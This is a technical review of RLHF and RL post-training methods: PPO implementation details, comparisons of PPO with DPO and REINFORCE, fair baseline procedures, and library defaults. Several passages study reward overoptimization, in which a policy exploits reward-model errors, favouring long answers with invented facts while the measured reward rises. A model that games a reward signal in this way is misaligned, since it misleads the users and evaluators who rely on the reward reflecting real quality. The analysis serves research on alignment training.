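Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with responses and collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. They measured how often labelers preferred each model's responses to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO. Supervised fine-tuning raised this win rate from 7% to 44%, and PPO raised it to 55%. The gain from PPO is about 4.5 times its standard error over the 805 test instructions, although that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

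One reproduction began with OpenAI's 2019 code and changed two details. It normalized advantages over the whole batch of 512 responses, because normalizing within small minibatches made training unstable. It initialized the value model from the reward model, which raised the learned reward much more than initializing it from the supervised model.

The plan was to run PPO for 390 steps, or ten passes over 20,000 prompts, but performance usually peaked very early. The best policy trained on simulated preferences came from step 40, after about one pass, so a developer who kept only the final checkpoint would have missed it.

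The simulated preferences came from 13 combinations of language models and prompts, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when the simulated judges evaluated it. When human labelers evaluated the same policy, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the supervised model's 44%. A policy trained on the choices of a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator had a 50% win rate with human labelers.

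Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization. In their explanation, inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and the policy learns to exploit its errors. The comparison only partly supports this, because the successful run differed in both annotators and noise. It does show that a ten-point gain with simulated judges can disappear with human judges.

The noise also changes how strongly a given KL coefficient penalizes drift. Suppose annotators prefer one response 90% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this to 70%, so the reward model learns a score difference of 0.85 instead of 2.20. The same coefficient would then penalize drift 2.6 times as heavily relative to the scores. This may be one reason Dubois and colleagues used 0.002 for simulated preferences and 0.02 for human ones.

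Response length makes the successful result harder to interpret. The average response grew from 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning to 637 after PPO, and both human and simulated judges preferred longer responses. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but responses were limited to 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) The PPO policy's win rate was higher than ChatGPT's 53%, but ChatGPT was instructed to stay under 1,000 characters. In a related evaluation without that restriction, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO policy won 44%.

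### When reward rises and responses get worse

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of PPO's code for chat models. The group, from Fudan University and ByteDance, also presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop as *Delve into PPO* (2023). They trained an English reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and a Chinese one on part of a set of 39,000 comparisons they commissioned. Most of their PPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model.

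The reward model's loss has an extra term meant to train the model to imitate the preferred response. The printed formula adds the log-likelihood of that response, but it should subtract it, because minimizing the loss as printed would make preferred responses less likely.

Reward-model accuracy was a poor predictor of PPO results. After 200 training steps, the reward models were about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO with a 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. Among the test pairs where the finished models' scores differed most from labelers' preferences, the Chinese model gave higher scores to longer responses with invented facts, and the English model gave low scores to honest admissions of ignorance.

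With ordinary PPO, the policy learned to exploit such faults. The reward kept rising and the training loss converged, yet neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses better. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, because the policy settles into a few patterns that score well. Three other quantities changed sharply while the reward still looked healthy:

- **KL divergence** from the reference model rose.
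- **Response length** rose.
- **Perplexity** fell. This measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step, and a value near 1 means the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single token at almost every step.

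Length and perplexity also changed early in runs that stayed stable, so neither proves collapse by itself. Another sign is the reward distribution, which kept its shape during stable training but developed a long tail after the collapse. An average would hide this tail.

### What PPO-max keeps

Zheng and colleagues tested common implementation details one by one and in combination, then put the useful ones into a version of PPO they call PPO-max, which trained stably for 10,000 steps.

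| Detail | What they found | Listed in PPO-max |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | same training pattern with and without it | no |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | steadier training | yes |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | similar effect, harder to tune | no |
| KL penalty in the reward | critical for long runs | yes |
| Entropy bonus | failed after a 10% change to its limit | no |
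| Training the value model before PPO | steadier start | yes |
| Clipping the value loss | conflicted with changes to advantages | yes |
| Clipping the overall gradient | no clear difference | yes |
| Pretraining loss | reduced the loss of general ability | yes |

The reward rule is

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. In one test, $\delta$ was 0.3. If rewards were normally distributed, about three quarters of responses would fall outside that range, so the policy would learn little more than whether a response was above or below average. Training was stable for a while at this setting, but the other metrics kept drifting upward, which suggests that a tight clip delays collapse without preventing it. Looser limits led to higher rewards and larger changes in the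 policy, though not necessarily to better responses. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose clip combined with other constraints.

The KL penalty was the most important of those constraints. With a coefficient of 0.05, it visibly corrected the later part of training. Clipping rewards makes the penalty more reliable. If the limit is 0.3 and the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, moving from an average score to the highest possible one gains 0.3, which offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of only 6 nats. The failed Pythia summarization runs had no such limit on the reward.

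Changing the limit on PPO's probability ratio clip hardly affected the results, and unlike the KL penalty, the clip didn't stabilize training. It acts only within a batch, so it can't stop the policy from drifting slowly over thousands of batches.

The description of PPO-max is unclear in two places. An appendix advises against mixing changes to rewards, advantages and the value loss, and names two combinations that converged. PPO-max uses a different combination, normalized rewards with a clipped value loss. The description also includes the pretraining loss, but PPO-max and PPO with the pretraining loss are separate models in the evaluation on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy fell less after PPO with the pretraining loss than after PPO-max, so the PPO-max model in that test apparently lacked that loss.

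### How much PPO improved the models

Human judges preferred the English PPO-max model to its supervised starting point on 62% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the supervised model on 5%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred PPO-max on 44% and the supervised model on 30%. Excluding ties, PPO-max won 93% of the harmlessness comparisons and 59% of the helpfulness comparisons.

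The helpfulness result is close to those of the other projects. trlX reports at least 60% against supervised models. AlpacaFarm's rates of 44% and 55% are against a third model, but the formula that reward models use for preferences can convert them into a direct comparison. It gives

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{0.551}{0.449}-\log\frac{0.443}{0.557}\right)\approx 0.61$$

The three projects used different models, data and judges, so the agreement may be partly luck. The judges' bias toward longer responses could also inflate all three figures. Still, it is reasonable to expect about 60% on helpfulness from a working PPO stage, and a much larger gain is a reason to check response lengths. Harmlessness can improve far more when the supervised model often complies with harmful requests.

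### Conflicting advice

Havrilla and colleagues found that scaling rewards by their standard deviation helped in trlX, while Zheng and colleagues saw no benefit. Since trlX also normalized advantages, scaling may have helped mainly by affecting the value model or the strength of the KL penalty.

The projects also disagree about how to initialize the value model. Dubois and colleagues found that starting from the reward model worked much better than starting from the supervised model. Zheng and colleagues found that both gave similar results, differing mainly early in training. These findings are compatible, since AlpacaFarm's policies often peaked within the first tenth of a run, before a value model with a slow start could catch up.

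Zheng and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model lost much of its language ability when they skipped supervised fine-tuning. Havrilla and colleagues skipped it successfully at 6.9 and 20 billion parameters, but not with smaller models. trlX's frozen layers may have protected what the model had learned in pretraining. Neither project tested this explanation, which would take one more run with all layers trainable.

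The importance of the KL penalty is also disputed. According to Zheng and colleagues, Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect from it. Zheng and colleagues found a value 50 times larger to be critical, but the coefficients aren't directly comparable because the rewards had different scales. None of the three open projects reports repeating its main comparisons with several training seeds, so chance could account for some of these disagreements.

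### What replaced these pipelines

By 2024, researchers were looking for alternatives to PPO that required less computation. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) called PPO overly sophisticated for language models and proposed a simpler algorithm without a value model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also removes the reward model and the sampling during training, and trains the policy directly on preference comparisons. DPO and PPO had the same win rate, 46.8%, in AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluation.

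*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) kept a full PPO pipeline to compare PPO with DPO. It varied the preference data, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO, three choices that the 2023 projects had mostly fixed in advance. Tulu 3, a family of open models the Allen Institute for AI released later that year, used DPO to train on preferences and kept PPO for a final stage with verifiable rewards.

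Of the libraries from this period, OpenRLHF and TRL were still maintained in mid-2026. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* describes version 0.10.2, which uses DeepSpeed for training and vLLM for generation and still has separate settings for PPO's value model. This version no longer accepts the option names of earlier releases, so anyone repeating an older run has to rename the options in the launch script or install the old version. Hugging Face still documents a PPO trainer in TRL.

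trlX appears dormant. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the repository's front page, lists only PPO and the offline method ILQL, and its instructions install PyTorch for CUDA 11.8, which dates from 2022. The code remains useful for checking how the published runs worked.

Open projects now mostly use DPO when they have preference comparisons and GRPO or its variants when a program can check the answer. They often train with TRL, OpenRLHF or verl. PPO remains a standard baseline, and Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of RLHF, still count it among the most widely adopted methods.

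## Comparing algorithms when their implementations differ

Papers that propose a new algorithm usually compare it with a baseline such as PPO, DPO or GRPO. Researchers often try many settings for their own method but run the baseline with the defaults from a library or an earlier paper. The baseline may also lack extras that the new method's code includes, as TRPO did in comparisons with PPO. The measured difference then reflects tuning and code as well as the algorithm.

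### Ten settings against one

Suppose two methods are equally good, and every setting a researcher might try gives a score drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. One method gets ten tries, of which the paper reports the best, and the other gets one. The expected best of $n$ draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

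where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Expected lead over a single try, in points | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The method with ten tries leads by 3.1 points on average. It wins 10 of every 11 such comparisons, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest.

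Rerunning the winning setting with a new seed removes only part of this lead. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 1.6 points and the seed adds another 1.2, the total standard deviation is 2.0, and the settings account for 64% of the variance. The winner would then score about 52.0% when rerun, instead of 53.1%. The remaining two points are a real advantage of that setting, but a search over the other method's settings would probably have found a similar advantage.

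The table also shows that search budgets don't need to match exactly. Going from ten tries to twenty adds only 0.7 points here, while going from one to ten adds 3.1.

### PPO against DPO

DPO minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

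where $y_w$ is again the preferred response. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO on dialogue, using learned rewards, and on programming problems, using test cases as a verifiable reward. They also added three details to PPO one at a time. The last of these lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its weights.

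| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training. A problem counts as solved on APPS if at least one of five programs passes, and on CodeContest if at least one of 1,000 does.

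On APPS, an iterative form of DPO, which trains on the model's own labeled programs, scored 34.2%. That was 16 points higher than the plainest version of PPO but 10 points lower than the last version. In dialogue, ordinary DPO scored 0.611 and the iterative form 0.678, both below even the plainest PPO. The extras therefore determined whether PPO beat DPO on APPS, but not in dialogue.

Xu and colleagues searched more narrowly for DPO. They swept its batch size, kept its learning rate at $10^{-6}$, and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, and settled on a learning rate half that of Xu and colleagues and a $\beta$ of 0.01, which is below the range they tested. The best values may differ between models, but a wider search could well have improved the DPO baseline.

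DPO's data and starting model mattered even more. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model. Iterative DPO matched that safety rate, but its responses were less helpful.

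On CodeContest, DPO fell to 0% and wrote meaningless code, although its starting model could solve some of the problems. That run's failure is weak evidence of how well DPO would do with a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy can minimize it while moving most of its probability to responses outside the dataset. PPO samples responses from the policy being trained and applies a KL penalty to them. The argument doesn't depend on tuning, but it shows only that DPO's loss permits such policies, not how often training produces them.

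### A smaller lead under closer conditions

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of the same five preference datasets. PPO's rewards came from learned reward models. Averaged over 11 benchmarks in six categories, PPO outscored DPO by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points on the five datasets, a mean of 0.7. A paired t-test on these five differences gives p ≈ 0.04, consistent with the significance the paper reports.

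The tuning was also more even. Besides the search for DPO, the researchers tried four KL coefficients for PPO, several batch sizes, repeated updates on the same batch, and up to three passes over the prompts. They ran the pilots for both algorithms on the same two datasets. The two algorithms used unequal amounts of computation, because over 95% of PPO's training time went to generating responses, a step DPO doesn't need.

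PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it leads by 12.1 points. On the other four, it trails by 0.2 points on average. The choice of data also mattered more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets. The evidence supports a small advantage for PPO in this setup, but a developer could easily lose it by choosing worse data.

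### PPO against REINFORCE

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF because the policy starts as a capable language model and its updates are rarely destructive. They compared it with simpler methods, using learned rewards. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a moving average of past rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

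$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} R_j\right)$$

The second form shows that, apart from a constant factor, this is the same as subtracting the group mean, as Dr. GRPO does. Two papers can therefore use different names for nearly the same advantage.

The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4. It compared each summary with the reference summary, and each dialogue response with the one that labelers preferred in Anthropic's dataset.

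| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Searching three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO probably made no difference, because every method ended up with $10^{-6}$, which was in both searches. That was also the lowest value in each search, so a lower rate might have worked better for any of the methods.

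The plain policy gradient in the table is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without the clip and the probability ratio. It beat PPO by 20 points on the Llama model. The most likely cause of the gap is $\lambda$, because Ahmadian and colleagues found that lowering it steadily reduced PPO's reward, while removing the clip hardly changed it. But the listed training settings don't give the value of $\lambda$ for the PPO baseline.

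The PPO policy's responses were also suspiciously short. On the Llama model they averaged 16.5 tokens, versus 39 for the plain policy gradient and 104 for DPO. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, PPO had more than doubled response length. A judge that favors longer responses would rate this PPO policy poorly, so the short responses needed investigating before anyone blamed the algorithm.

The comparison with REINFORCE still shows that a method with no value model and few settings can do well with little tuning, which is an advantage for a developer who can't run a search over settings. It doesn't show that a well-tuned PPO would do worse.

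### Conflicting results on the same dialogue data

All three studies used Anthropic's dialogue data, but they reached different conclusions about whether PPO or DPO performs better. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead, Ahmadian and colleagues found it far behind, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a tie, with benchmark averages of 57.9 and 57.8. Two of them measured how often GPT-4 chose the response from a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy over the preferred response in the dataset.

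| Method | Xu and colleagues | Ahmadian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55% | 62% |
| PPO | 57% | 32% |

The DPO results are similar, while the PPO results differ by 25 points. The studies used different generations of Llama, and Xu and colleagues judged only 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Neither fact easily explains why only the PPO results differ so much. Differences in the PPO code and settings are a better explanation. One known difference is that Xu and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, the value that worked best for Ahmadian and colleagues.

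Xu and colleagues' direct comparison is also uncertain because the test was small. GPT-4 preferred PPO on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Two equal policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

### Eight algorithms in one program

Implementing the algorithms in a shared program removes many of these differences. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with eight algorithms that shared a data pipeline, optimizer and evaluation code. Including further experiments, the study has about 240 runs. The training data came from GSM8K, grade-school math problems with checkable answers, so the results concern correctness rather than human preferences.

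The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. KTO trains on single responses labeled good or bad. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and divides each log-probability by the response length. SGRPO is GRPO with the usual per-token ratios, GSPO uses one ratio per response, and CISPO limits the ratios in another way. The table omits IPO, a variant of DPO. A dash means the model was not trained.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
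|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.15% | 5.2% | – | – |

Among the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the ranking reverses with model size. SimPO is the worst up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning goes from best at 1.5 and 3 billion to worst at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but LoRA made almost no difference at 3 billion, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

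Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters comes from the table's use of strict matching, which requires answers in an exact format. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO's accuracy falls from 85.8% to 80.9% and that of supervised fine-tuning rises from 76.4% to 80.3%, so the gap shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6. Li says that formatting drives the reversal, so the safest reading is that SimPO taught the larger model to format its answers rather than making it much better at mathematics. Strict matching also explains the low scores at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scores 62.9% under the flexible rule.

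Another experiment compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

A variant that is not significantly better than DPO may still be better. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, beat DPO by 4.1 points with p = 0.013, but the corrected threshold was 0.0026. If all 19 variants were equal to DPO and the standard deviation between seeds was 2 points, the highest score would exceed the true average by only about 1.6 points. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but with that standard deviation and the corrected threshold, the difference would have to be about seven points to give the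 same chance. ORPO is therefore worth testing on a larger scale.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Every method in Li's core comparison used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Using the same value prevents one method from being tried at more learning rates than another, but it can still favor whichever method happens to suit that value.

SimPO shows the problem most clearly. It has the same $\beta = 0.1$ as DPO, but its loss uses average log-probabilities per token and a target margin $\gamma$:

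$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the response lengths. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy reaches the target margin only when the average log-probabilities per token differ by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ nats, which makes a typical token of the preferred response about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the other response. The gradient therefore stays large on pairs that the policy already separates well. A larger $\beta$ would make the target much easier to reach, so SimPO's poor scores may be due to this setting rather than the method.

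CISPO's 0.15% means 2 correct answers out of 1,319, compared with 258 for the starting model. According to the logs, 73% to 85% of CISPO's terms were clipped and the KL divergence became an invalid number. The run failed, so its place in a ranking is not evidence of how well the algorithm works.

Li also found a bug that hid the variation between runs. PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which sets the order of the training data, uses seed 0 unless the program passes another. The framework didn't pass the run's seed, so runs with different seeds were identical for methods that train on a fixed dataset. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

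After the fix, DPO averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the original figure had been about two points too high. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.0. The 7-billion-parameter results still show a standard deviation of zero for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, so each result effectively comes from a single run. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size could be due to chance.

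In the 20-variant experiment, twelve variants each ended with the same loss on all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds. The evaluation always chose the most likely token, so identical models should give identical answers. It is therefore unclear what the reported spread measures, and the p-values depend on that spread.

All 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705, so a small search for each method would have been affordable. The shared program is still valuable because others can run that search without adding new code differences.

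### Final performance and speed

Li compared the methods after short training runs. Such a comparison can't distinguish a method that learns slowly from one that would never catch up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the accuracy on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. $A$ is the accuracy that the run approaches as compute grows, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the GPU-hours needed for half the total gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the rise.

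Two invented recipes both start at 0.30 with $B=1.5$. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 3,000. The faster recipe leads 0.41 to 0.35 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.52 to 0.59 after 16,000, so using a short comparison to choose a recipe for a long run would lead to the wrong choice.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They first changed one choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO. Then they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted each one in a separate run of 16,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of the same recipe had ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so they treated differences up to 0.02 as noise.

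| Choice | Effect in early tests | Effect of reverting it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | much higher ceiling | similar ceiling, slower ($B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77) |
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | little change |
| Token averaging within each prompt's group | highest ceiling of three rules | ceiling within noise |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | similar to the alternatives | ceiling within noise |
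| Leaving out prompts whose responses all get the same reward | higher ceiling | ceiling within noise |
| Sending new weights to the generators as soon as they are ready | similar ceiling, much faster | ceiling within noise |

Larger batches, a longer response limit and a larger model also raised the ceiling. With a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with higher performance.

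In ScaleRL, a recipe that already works, reverting any single choice lowered the performance ceiling by no more than the noise. This is the strongest evidence that not every detail decides the outcome. The same detail can still matter greatly in a weaker recipe. For example, the 32-bit output layer reduces the mismatch between training and inference, which harmed the baseline but which ScaleRL tolerated. On a mixture-of-experts model, the higher precision helped ScaleRL too.

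Reverting one choice at a time also can't show what happens when several are wrong together. The original baseline lacked most of these choices and became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were overlong.

The ceilings from the early tests are less certain than those from the long runs because most of the early tests lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears beyond the budget of most projects, and that several studies fit accuracy to the logarithm of computation rather than to a curve that levels off. Its extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to twice the computation used for the fit. A claim about a ceiling far beyond that range depends on the curve having the right shape.

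CISPO came last in Li's study and won in this one. Khatri and colleagues' version multiplies each token's gradient by a capped ratio:

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\epsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The stop-gradient operation $\text{sg}$ treats the ratio as a constant, so a token keeps its gradient however large the ratio becomes. Li lists a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 on both sides and calls the method sentence-level. The two programs may therefore implement different rules under the same name.

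Even careful studies change methods when they reimplement them. Khatri and colleagues' tests of DAPO's loss leave out dynamic sampling, and their version of DAPO's length penalty applies only to correct responses. Their comparison of ScaleRL with published recipes also has the usual imbalance, because they chose ScaleRL's parts by testing them on the same kind of problems they used for the comparison. *Tricks or Traps?* proposed a different simple recipe, which beat GRPO and DAPO in experiments with smaller models and less computation than ScaleRL's.

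### Two kinds of noise

A trained model's score varies from one run of a test to the next, and retraining the model with a different seed also changes its score. Rerunning the test on one trained model measures only the first kind of variation.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) tested every model three times on each task and reported standard errors. It used supervised fine-tuning on agents' recorded work, not reinforcement learning, but the evaluation problem is the same. The standard errors were usually about 1.5 points on a set of 100 software tasks, and they don't include variation between training runs.

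A single label for a set of results can also hide real differences. Raoof and colleagues call the differences between six ways of rewriting the task descriptions "within noise". That is reasonable for the few highest averages, but on the software tasks one method scored 24.3% and another 10.7%, a gap of more than six standard errors.

The number of questions also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. A model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of 1.4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 problems and 9 points on a single attempt at AIME's 30. Li also tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on 5,000 harder problems. The highest and lowest scores were only 0.54 points apart, less than the 0.6-point standard error of a single model's score, so the changed ranking there could be due to chance.

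The number of training seeds needed depends on the variation between runs, $s$, and the difference worth detecting, $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. If $s$ is 2 points, detecting a one-point gain takes about 64 runs per method, and a four-point gain takes four or five. If $s$ is 0.6, as for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters after the seed fix, six or seven runs are enough for one point. Many published gains of about a point therefore can't be told apart from luck with the one or two runs that support them.

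### A procedure for a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether one algorithm is better than another can take the following steps.

1. **Put both algorithms in one program.** They should share the data, reward, generation settings, response limit and evaluation. Where one algorithm reduces to the other, the program can test this directly. PPO with $\lambda=1$, no clip and no ratio should give the same gradients as the plain policy gradient on a saved batch.

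2. **Repair the baseline before tuning anything.** A baseline that scores below its starting model, as PPO did on APPS, or whose responses become extremely short needs debugging. Its score should also come close to the best published result for a similar model.

3. **Give both sides the same search budget.** The budget should count pilot runs and cover the settings specific to each method, such as PPO's $\lambda$ or SimPO's margin. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range should grow. Reporting the expected best score after one, five and ten tries shows readers which method is easier to tune.

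4. **Choose on one set of problems and report on another.** After the search, the developer reruns each winning setting with new seeds and reports all of those runs. The data order in the first batch should differ between seeds, which would have exposed the bug in Li's framework.

5. **Test every extra with both algorithms.** If the new method comes with a larger batch or advantage normalization, the baseline should get it too, and the new method should also run without it. With two algorithms and one extra, this takes four combinations. Several extras may require testing them as a bundle first and then removing them one at a time.

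6. **Compare more than one endpoint.** The developer plots accuracy against computation, including the cost of generating responses, and repeats the comparison at the model size intended for use. For verifiable rewards, scoring the answers with both a strict and a flexible rule shows whether a gain is only in formatting. For learned rewards, human or model judges should compare responses of similar length.

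## Recording a run so that others can repeat it

A baseline is useful to later researchers only if they can run it again. A description such as "We trained with GRPO in TRL, using the default settings" doesn't give them enough information to do so, because the name GRPO refers to different losses in different libraries, and defaults change between versions.

### What "GRPO" selects

TRL has a single GRPO trainer, and Masters and colleagues count five incompatible GRPO variants in its configuration file. Four are loss types that average the loss differently. The fifth is the choice between token-level and sequence-level probability ratios, but this is a separate setting. Either ratio can be used with any of the four loss types, so there are eight combinations.

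Reproducing a paper's method can require changing several of these settings together. For GSPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists sequence-level ratios, a loss type of `grpo` and a KL coefficient of 0. A developer who changes only the ratios keeps TRL's default token averaging, which gives LUSPO's loss, up to a common divisor, instead of GSPO's.

In verl, users choose the advantage and the loss separately. The nano-verl program is derived from verl, and its document *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three settings that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO. nano-verl's default configuration leaves the KL loss off, with a comment that it should be on for GRPO. A developer who selects GRPO's advantages and changes nothing else therefore trains without GRPO's KL penalty.

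*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces the options of seven open-source frameworks through their commit histories. The table combines its findings with the frameworks' documentation.

| Default | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | documentation for 1.4.0 (May 2026), code of 16 October 2026 | nano-verl's configuration, code of 16 October 2026 | code of 17 September 2026 |
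| Loss averaging | token averaging | depends on `loss_agg_mode` | no option listed for token averaging |
| KL penalty | coefficient 0 | KL loss off | depends on a coefficient, which can be 0 |
| Overlong responses | no filter or length penalty | no filter or length penalty | no filter or length penalty |
| Mismatch correction | truncated weights when vLLM generates | off | off |

If a framework has no option for a choice, a reader has to find the rule in the loss function. A record needs separate entries for the training and validation temperatures, because they can differ. For example, verl 0.4.1's configuration sets the temperature to 0 and turns sampling off for validation.

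### Two papers that both used the defaults

TRL's defaults changed considerably in about a year. The first column comes from its documentation of early 2025, and the second from a copy of the documentation made in April 2026.

| Default | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaging | sequence averaging | token averaging |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mismatch correction with vLLM | none | truncated weights |
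| Responses per prompt | 8 | 8 |
| Response limit | 256 tokens | 256 tokens |

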